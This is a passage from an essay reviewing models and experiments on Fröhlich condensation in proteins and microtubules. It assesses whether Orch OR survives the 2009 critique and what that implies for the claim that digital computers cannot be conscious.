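Preto's 2012 study calculated fluctuations in the number of quanta as well as the averages. He simulated 10,000 random histories of four modes, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 terahertz. With a weak energy supply, the numbers of quanta stayed close to their thermal distribution. With a strong supply, both the average and the spread increased in the lowest mode. Preto loosely compared this change to what happens to light at the threshold of a laser. Since his derivation assumes decoherence, the comparison applies to numbers of quanta, not to phases, and the result could support only a weak or strong condensate.

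Xu and colleagues, whose three-mode model kept the coherence, were mainly interested in magnons, which are waves of magnetization in a solid. They traced the weaker condensation in their quantum version to correlations between the modes. In the semi-classical version, a high count in one mode tended to go with a low count in another, which sharpened the condensation. Quantum correlations instead narrowed the differences between the modes. The model allows a modest condensate with some coherence, but only under a coherent pump.

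The most detailed quantum treatment of a protein is by Zhang, Agarwal and Scully (2019), in *Quantum Fluctuations in the Fröhlich Condensate of Molecular Vibrations*. They modeled bovine serum albumin as 201 modes, the lowest at 0.314 terahertz, in surroundings at 280 K, and tracked both the number of quanta and the phase of the lowest mode. Condensation begins when the supply to each mode exceeds

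$$r_c=\frac{\varphi_0}{D+1}\left(1+\frac{\varphi_0}{\chi}\right)$$

where $D+1$ is the number of modes. With their values for the protein, this is about 2.6 billion quanta per second.

At 220 billion quanta per second, 69 percent of the quanta are in the lowest mode. By their formulas, that is about 7,300 quanta with a total energy of 9.5 electronvolts, as much as splitting 19 ATP molecules releases. This strong condensate illustrates why the 2009 group associated strong condensates with extremely large energies. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a 50 percent share would take 20 picowatts per protein molecule. To deliver that much power to one protein, a cell would have to split about 250 million ATP molecules per second, far more than any known enzyme can.

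The result for the phase in the 2018 preprint *Quantum fluctuations in Fröhlich condensate of molecular vibrations driven far from equilibrium* is harder to reconcile with the 2009 paper. The phase of the lowest mode lasts about 0.2 nanoseconds without pumping and 3.3 nanoseconds when supplied with 100 billion quanta per second. The longer time is about 1,000 periods of the vibration, whereas the 2009 group had put the lifetime of coherence below one period. The two models assume different damping, and even the unpumped mode keeps its phase for nearly 70 periods. The 2009 lifetime is therefore not a limit on every phase in a protein vibration.

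The longer lifetime makes only a limited difference to Orch OR. It is still more than seven million times shorter than 25 milliseconds, though only about three times shorter than the 10 nanoseconds in Hameroff and Penrose's later alternative. It is also the lifetime of a single vibration's phase, not of a superposition of different tubulin states.

Zhang and colleagues looked separately for behavior that no classical wave could show, by testing whether the number of quanta would fluctuate less than in ideal laser light. At a supply of 220 billion quanta per second, the number still fluctuates more than in laser light. Making it fluctuate less would take 2.98 trillion quanta per second, which exceeds the frequency of the vibration and would bring in other effects, such as ionization. They concluded that the condensate is feasible at room temperature but its non-classical statistics would be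 smeared out. Their calculation could therefore support a strong condensate with a fairly steady phase, but not one in a single quantum state.

Zhang and colleagues preferred proteins such as the one they modeled to microtubules because of their vibration frequencies. The lengthwise vibrations of microtubules that respond most to electromagnetic fields probably have frequencies of billions of cycles per second, well below those of the protein vibrations in the model. Exciting a condensate in microtubules would therefore take much more pumping power, and they called the possibility of observing one "somewhat remote."

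### Laboratory tests

In the best-known experiment, from 2015, Lundholm and colleagues exposed crystals of lysozyme, an enzyme from chicken egg white, to 0.4-terahertz radiation. They used X-ray crystallography to compare the protein's structure with and without the radiation, and found that the radiation slightly compressed one long helix. They estimated that the effect lasted microseconds to milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues take the damping rate of the relevant vibration to be about a billion per second, so the vibration should lose its energy in about a nanosecond, a thousand to a million times sooner. Lundholm and colleagues attributed the difference to Fröhlich condensation.

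In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the total number of quanta decays at the ordinary damping rate regardless of how many are in the lowest mode, so condensation alone would not keep the energy in the protein for a millisecond unless that mode were unusually well isolated. The vibration could instead have set off a slower change in the protein's shape, which then persisted by itself. X-rays show where the atoms are on average, but not how much energy each mode holds or whether its phase is steady.

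The experiment could therefore support at most a weak condensate. Press coverage claimed more, as in Nanowerk's *Quantum coherent-like state observed in a biological protein for the first time* (2015). A 2021 review, *Cellular effects of terahertz waves*, also counts the experiment as the first observation of Fröhlich condensation in a protein.

In the experiment on bovine serum albumin, published in 2018, researchers attached dye molecules to the protein and excited them with a blue laser. The dyes gave off most of the energy as light and passed some of the rest to the protein's vibrations. A pronounced absorption feature then appeared near 0.314 terahertz. A condensate might appear at this frequency, and a strong one is conceivable if most of the energy was in the corresponding vibrational mode. But an absorption feature alone does not show how the energy was distributed, and Preto and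 colleagues wrote in 2025 that a clear connection with condensation had yet to be established. *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology*, published in January 2026, gives a more confident assessment, describing experimental evidence as accumulating in several proteins.

Some of the newer experiments, including work on R-phycoerythrin from 2022 and 2025, test a consequence of Fröhlich's idea, which is that two proteins vibrating strongly at the same frequency should attract each other over long distances. The interaction energy should fall with the cube of the distance. Gori and colleagues cite measurements of how proteins diffuse in solution, and direct observations of proteins clustering, as evidence for this attraction. Their theory of the force treats each protein as a classical oscillating dipole, a pair of opposite charges moving back and forth. Because the theory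 is classical, even a conclusive measurement of the force would be evidence of a weak or strong condensate, not of a single quantum state.

*Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes* (2021) reports a search for similar effects in solution, using terahertz irradiation and small-angle X-ray scattering, which measures the overall shape of dissolved molecules. The samples included bovine serum albumin and microtubules, at radiation intensities of up to 6.8 milliwatts per square centimeter. The search found no change in shape under any of the conditions. However, this method could have missed a local change like the compressed helix in lysozyme.

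The radiation in the 2021 search was also far weaker than the pumping in Zhang and colleagues' model. They estimated that putting half the quanta in the lowest mode of bovine serum albumin by direct terahertz pumping would take a laser of about 8 watts focused on 40,000 square micrometers, or 20,000 watts per square centimeter. That is about three million times the highest intensity in the search. The null result counts against claims that weak terahertz radiation reshapes proteins, but it does not rule out a condensate under much stronger pumping. Using terahertz radiation to test for a condensate in solution would be difficult, because water absorbs the radiation so strongly that heating becomes the main source of structural change above a few watts per square centimeter. Pumping through attached dyes avoids much of this heating.

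## Whether Orch OR still needs Fröhlich condensation, and what follows for conscious machines

Nobody has derived or observed a coherent Fröhlich condensate in a protein, so Orch OR's prospects depend on whether it can work without one. Penrose's collapse rule does not require Fröhlich's mechanism, and by 2014 he and Hameroff had also replaced the qubit that the mechanism was meant to protect. But the theory still needs a way to hold billions of tubulins in a joint quantum state, and its defenders have not demonstrated one. This gap weakens the claim that computers cannot be conscious because they lack the brain's quantum processes.

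### The tubulin switch

The same five scientists published a companion paper on the qubit in 2009. A qubit based on tubulin's two shapes, as in the original Orch OR, has to vibrate back and forth between them, but Reimers and colleagues recalled finding that tubulin's change of shape is an irreversible chemical reaction. According to Hameroff and Penrose's account of the companion paper, only the splitting of GTP, a fuel molecule similar to ATP, could drive the change. Splitting GTP releases heat, which leaves a trace of the switch in the surroundings, and such traces cause decoherence.

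Energy use was another problem. Hameroff and Penrose estimate the computing power of microtubules by assuming a billion tubulins per neuron, each switching 10 million times a second. If every switch used one GTP, at about half an electronvolt, a single neuron would consume 0.8 milliwatts. The 20,000 neurons involved in a conscious moment would consume 16 watts, most of the power a human brain uses. Hameroff and Penrose agreed that driving the switches this way would be prohibitive. They said that Orch OR did not need large changes of shape and called their early illustrations of such changes "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading."

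The companion paper also objected to the idea that electrons control the switch. Several of tubulin's amino acids contain rings like that of benzene, whose mobile electrons spread around the whole ring and so cannot switch between two positions. Hameroff and Penrose accepted this for a single ring but replied that Orch OR had always involved two or more neighboring rings, coupled by London forces, the weak attractions between fluctuating electron clouds.

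### The reply on Fröhlich condensation

Hameroff and Penrose conceded much less to the PNAS paper. They objected that it had modeled a microtubule as a one-dimensional chain of tubulins, and they preferred a simulation by Samsonovich and colleagues that treated the microtubule wall as a two-dimensional sheet with joined edges. In that simulation, the vibrations peaked where other proteins attach to real microtubules. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, repeats the objection to the one-dimensional model.

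A different geometry would change the modes' frequencies and couplings, but Fröhlich's energy supply would still be random, and this randomness is the main obstacle to coherence in the 2009 analysis. The peaks in the two-dimensional simulation show where the vibration is strong, as they would on a drumhead, so they are not evidence of a quantum phase.

Hameroff and Penrose also described both strong and coherent condensates as quantum, although Reimers and colleagues required a single quantum state only for coherent ones. In Hameroff and Penrose's view, experiments on single microtubules had superseded the simulations anyway.

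### A new qubit

In the revised theory, the two states of a qubit are opposite orientations of dipoles along helical pathways through the microtubule. The dipoles may be electric, with separated charges, or magnetic, arising from electron spin. Hameroff and Penrose favored the magnetic version and also mentioned nuclear spins, which can stay isolated from their surroundings for long periods.

Reimers and colleagues replied that a serious version of Orch OR must specify the qubit's quantum states, what entangles the qubits, and what keeps them coherent for long enough. They argued that London-force dipoles are fluctuations, and that Hameroff and Penrose had not explained how to get two definite states from them or said which nuclei would carry the spins. The critics thought the original qubit had been a reasonable idea to test but its replacement was too vague to test.

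Hameroff and Penrose defended the theory as scientifically justified in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014). In their review, they had already described the move away from changes of shape as a clarification, and some of the history supports them. Hameroff recalls that when he and Penrose first calculated the collapse time in 1994, they assumed that each atomic nucleus moved by a few femtometers (10⁻¹⁵ meters). Large changes of shape were therefore never part of that calculation, and dropping them did not change the estimate of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

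The critics instead saw the change as a withdrawal under pressure. Hameroff and Penrose's own list of recent changes to the theory supports this view. They introduced the list by saying that some aspects of Orch OR had evolved in response to constructive criticism, and they included the move from shapes to dipoles, "avoiding heat and energy issues." McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, calls the theory "a work in progress" and thinks it is reasonable to speak of variants.

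The change thus clarifies the collapse calculation but is a retreat on the qubit. Hameroff and Penrose still listed Fröhlich's pumping among the possible protections against decoherence, and they compared the mechanism they now proposed in tubulin to his. Wiest also cites Fröhlich-type models as showing that pumped dipoles can settle into stable coherent states in warm conditions. The 2009 argument still applies wherever defenders rely on such pumping. A version of Orch OR without it avoids the argument but needs another source of coherence.

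### From picoseconds to milliseconds

A conscious moment of 25 milliseconds is roughly nine to twelve orders of magnitude longer than the 0.01 to 30 picoseconds that Reimers and colleagues gave for quantum processes involving electron motion. They argued that even slight coupling to electron motion would make a qubit lose coherence too soon. Those picosecond times do not apply to a nuclear spin well isolated from the electrons.

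Defenders of Orch OR have calculated longer times than the physicist Max Tegmark, who estimated that superpositions in microtubules last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, assuming that the superposed states lie 24 nanometers apart. Hameroff and Penrose replied that the nuclei in Orch OR move only a few femtometers, about ten million times less, which would extend the time to about 10⁻⁶ seconds. They credit Hagan and colleagues with a fuller recalculation that gave 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, put the Hagan group's estimates at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ seconds and call such times sufficient. Even the longest of these estimates, 10⁻³ seconds, is 25 times too short for the original version of Orch OR.

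The femtometer correction also fits poorly with the electric version of the new qubit. Hameroff and Penrose derive the tiny movement of the nuclei from electrons shifting by about a nanometer, and the surroundings would respond to that much larger movement of charge. If Tegmark's decoherence time is inversely proportional to the separation, a one-nanometer separation gives only two or three picoseconds. Magnetic dipoles might avoid this problem, but Hameroff and Penrose concede that their effect on the position of the nuclei is "less clear." Without displaced mass, the collapse rule gives no conscious moment. A suitable qubit would have to move enough mass to collapse on time while barely disturbing its surroundings.

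Hameroff and Penrose's alternative with slow beats reduces the time a superposition must last to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ seconds. In their example, two quantum oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz produce a beat of 40 cycles a second. Ordinarily, a superposition this brief could not reveal a 40-hertz difference between its frequencies. The proposal therefore depends on a new rule, under which the superposition collapses into a classical oscillation at the beat frequency instead of into one of two locations.

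Under the collapse rule, halving the time doubles the number of tubulins required. A joint superposition of many tubulins can lose its coherence when the surroundings disturb just one of them. In the original version, 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins must last 25 milliseconds. If disturbances strike each tubulin independently, each would have to go about 16 years between disturbances on average. The faster version requires the same interval, because the number of tubulins multiplied by the time does not change. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, mention that qubits spread along helical pathways might resist errors, which could relax the requirement by an unknown amount.

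### Recent experiments on microtubules

Much of the newer evidence for Orch OR comes from anesthesia. Wiest's laboratory gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and found that they took significantly longer to lose consciousness under the anesthetic isoflurane, a large difference of 1.9 standard deviations. Ma and Wang cite a study in mice that broadly replicated the effect with other drugs. These results are good evidence that microtubules play some part in anesthesia. But microtubules also carry materials through neurons and give them structure, so the experiments do not show that the drugs act on a quantum state.

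Optical experiments test for quantum effects more directly. One group measured how long the amino acid tryptophan glows in microtubules after absorbing light, and found that the absorbed energy migrates about 6.6 nanometers, less than the length of one tubulin. Ma and Wang estimate that the energy lasts about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Ordinary random hopping between molecules does not easily explain the distance, and anesthetics reduced that distance. But the duration of the glow shows how long the energy remains, and a superposition can lose its phase coherence long before the energy is gone.

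Another group reported superradiance in microtubules, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light faster than they would separately. Their evidence was that microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the light they absorbed as they formed larger structures. Wiest reasonably treats this as direct evidence of quantum effects at room temperature. However, superradiance shortens the life of an excited state, and Orch OR needs a long-lived superposition that displaces mass.

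Anirban Bandyopadhyay and colleagues have found electrical resonances in single microtubules at kilohertz, megahertz and gigahertz frequencies. Hameroff and Penrose convert a resonance at 10 kilohertz into a coherence time of 10⁻⁴ seconds, but that is only the period of one oscillation, and classical objects such as guitar strings resonate too. Bandyopadhyay's group has also reported resonances that span several cultured neurons and affect their firing. Ma and Wang consider this important support for a biological role, but they say independent researchers have not yet established whether the resonances meet Orch OR's quantum conditions in an intact brain.

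The only evidence Wiest cites from living human brains is a set of MRI signals, synchronized with the heartbeat, that Kerskens and Pérez attributed to entanglement. Wiest says a critic of this interpretation offered no classical explanation, but Ma and Wang report that the critic did suggest classical causes, including blood flow and the brain's pulsation with each heartbeat. They know of no independent replication. Even if the interpretation is correct, the signals come from the nuclear spins of hydrogen, not from superposed tubulins.

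In *Orch OR*, Hameroff proposes that the theory would effectively fail if microtubules had no quantum optical states, or if anesthetics did not dampen them. Results so far, mostly from isolated microtubules, are favorable on both points. But they do not establish the coherence Orch OR requires, which is a joint state of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins lasting 25 milliseconds, or of far more tubulins for a shorter time. Sergi and colleagues, who want to strengthen Orch OR, acknowledge that entanglement between neurons "has yet to be proven."

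### The quantum objection to conscious computers

The argument from quantum physics against conscious computers has three premises:

1. Consciousness requires a certain quantum process.
2. Conscious brains have this process.
3. Digital computers do not have it.

The first and third premises imply that digital computers are not conscious. The second is needed because people are conscious, and a conscious brain without the process would be a counterexample to the first premise, that consciousness requires the process.

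In 2009, Reimers and colleagues argued against the second premise for one process, quantum computation sustained by coherent Fröhlich condensation. If they are right, people are conscious without this process, so we can't deny that a computer is conscious just because it lacks the process too. The computer may still lack something else that consciousness requires.

Defenders can substitute a broader process, such as orchestrated collapse by any means. The 2009 calculation does not refute this version, but there is also no evidence that brains sustain such a process. The first premise then needs an independent argument that ordinary physical processes could not produce consciousness.

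Wiest offers an argument based on the unity of experience. We experience the color and shape of an apple together, although different parts of the brain process them. He argues that a classical system always reduces to local interactions between its parts, so no classical whole can have effects of its own, whereas an entangled state is a genuine whole. If he is right, no classical computer could have a unified experience. But this argument also requires widespread entanglement in the brain. If brains lack such entanglement, then either experience can be unified without it or our experience is less unified than it seems.

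### Objections that do not depend on Fröhlich

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem does not depend on microtubules. In the talk *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, Penrose (2019) used examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is "something essentially distinct from computation." If he is right, the brain must contain a non-computable process, and ruling out one candidate would only mean that nobody has found it yet. He told Nautilus, in the interview *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*, that accommodating consciousness would take "a major revolution in our understanding of the physical world."

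The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Penrose at a symposium in 2016. In *Can computers become conscious?*, he argued that people have no infallible way to see whether a set of mathematical rules is consistent. They use trial and error, he wrote, and Gödel's theorem "presents no obstruction to a computer program using that same process." He also asked why non-computable powers would explain consciousness, since a machine that could solve uncomputable problems seems just as robotic as any other. The first objection undermines the claim that human understanding is non-computable, and the second applies even if that claim is true. Penrose's argument concerns understanding, so it would not by itself rule out a computer that felt pain but understood nothing.

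At the same event, according to Aaronson, Penrose suggested arguing from evolution instead of Gödel. He argued that a specific algorithm for finding mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection must have produced a general capacity to understand, which he considers non-algorithmic. Aaronson answered that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose also assumes that a general capacity cannot be an algorithm, which is the point in dispute.

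Aaronson nevertheless thinks that people who deny consciousness to computers must say what makes the brain relevantly different, and he credits Penrose with being almost alone in trying. He raises a possible difference of his own as an open question. Anyone can copy a program and rerun it from the same starting point, but quantum mechanics forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state. If a person's consciousness depends on details at that level, nobody could duplicate it like software. This would not require the brain to keep billions of tubulins coherent, so the 2009 argument does not affect it.

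The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that consciousness involves the nuclear spins of phosphorus in clusters of calcium phosphate. Fröhlich condensation has no role in this idea either. But researchers dispute whether the clusters can preserve entanglement, and nobody has observed it in them. In one test, researchers deepened anesthesia in mice by lowering their calcium, then reversed the effect with calcium whose nuclei either had spin or did not. The two kinds of calcium showed no significant difference, which Ma and Wang count as evidence against the proposal.

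Other objections to conscious computers do not involve quantum mechanics. The philosopher John Searle attributes consciousness to the brain's biological causal powers, which running a program would not reproduce. Aaronson objects that this only restates the problem unless Searle says what the powers are. Hameroff's early objection was that computers would need far more capacity than artificial intelligence researchers expected. He estimated that microtubules give the brain 10²⁷ operations a second, against the 10¹⁶ that the researchers had calculated from synapses, and told them: "Simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain!" On his estimate, a computer equivalent to the brain would take longer to build but would still be possible. The estimate also depends on an unproven rate of computation in tubulin.

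### Which machines Orch OR would exclude

If Orch OR is true, an ordinary digital computer is not conscious, however well it imitates a person. Collapses would still occur in its chips, as they do in all matter, and Hameroff and Penrose attribute a trace of "proto-conscious" experience to each. But these collapses would be random and carry no meaningful information. Simulating a brain on the computer would not make it conscious, because the simulation would represent orchestrated collapses without producing them.

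A standard quantum computer would not be conscious under Orch OR either. The theory requires a superposition to stay isolated until it collapses under its own gravity, with a non-computable influence on the result. A quantum computer's qubits can be in superposition, but its computation ends in a measurement with a random outcome.

Orch OR does not restrict the collapses it associates with consciousness to living cells. Hameroff and Penrose discuss possible conscious creatures on the surface of neutron stars, and Penrose maintains that the conscious brain is a product of physical laws. The 4 × 10¹⁴ carbon nuclei needed for a collapse within 25 milliseconds weigh about 8 billionths of a gram. If engineers could keep that much matter in an isolated superposition and make it carry out an organized quantum computation, Orch OR would give no reason to deny that the machine was conscious.
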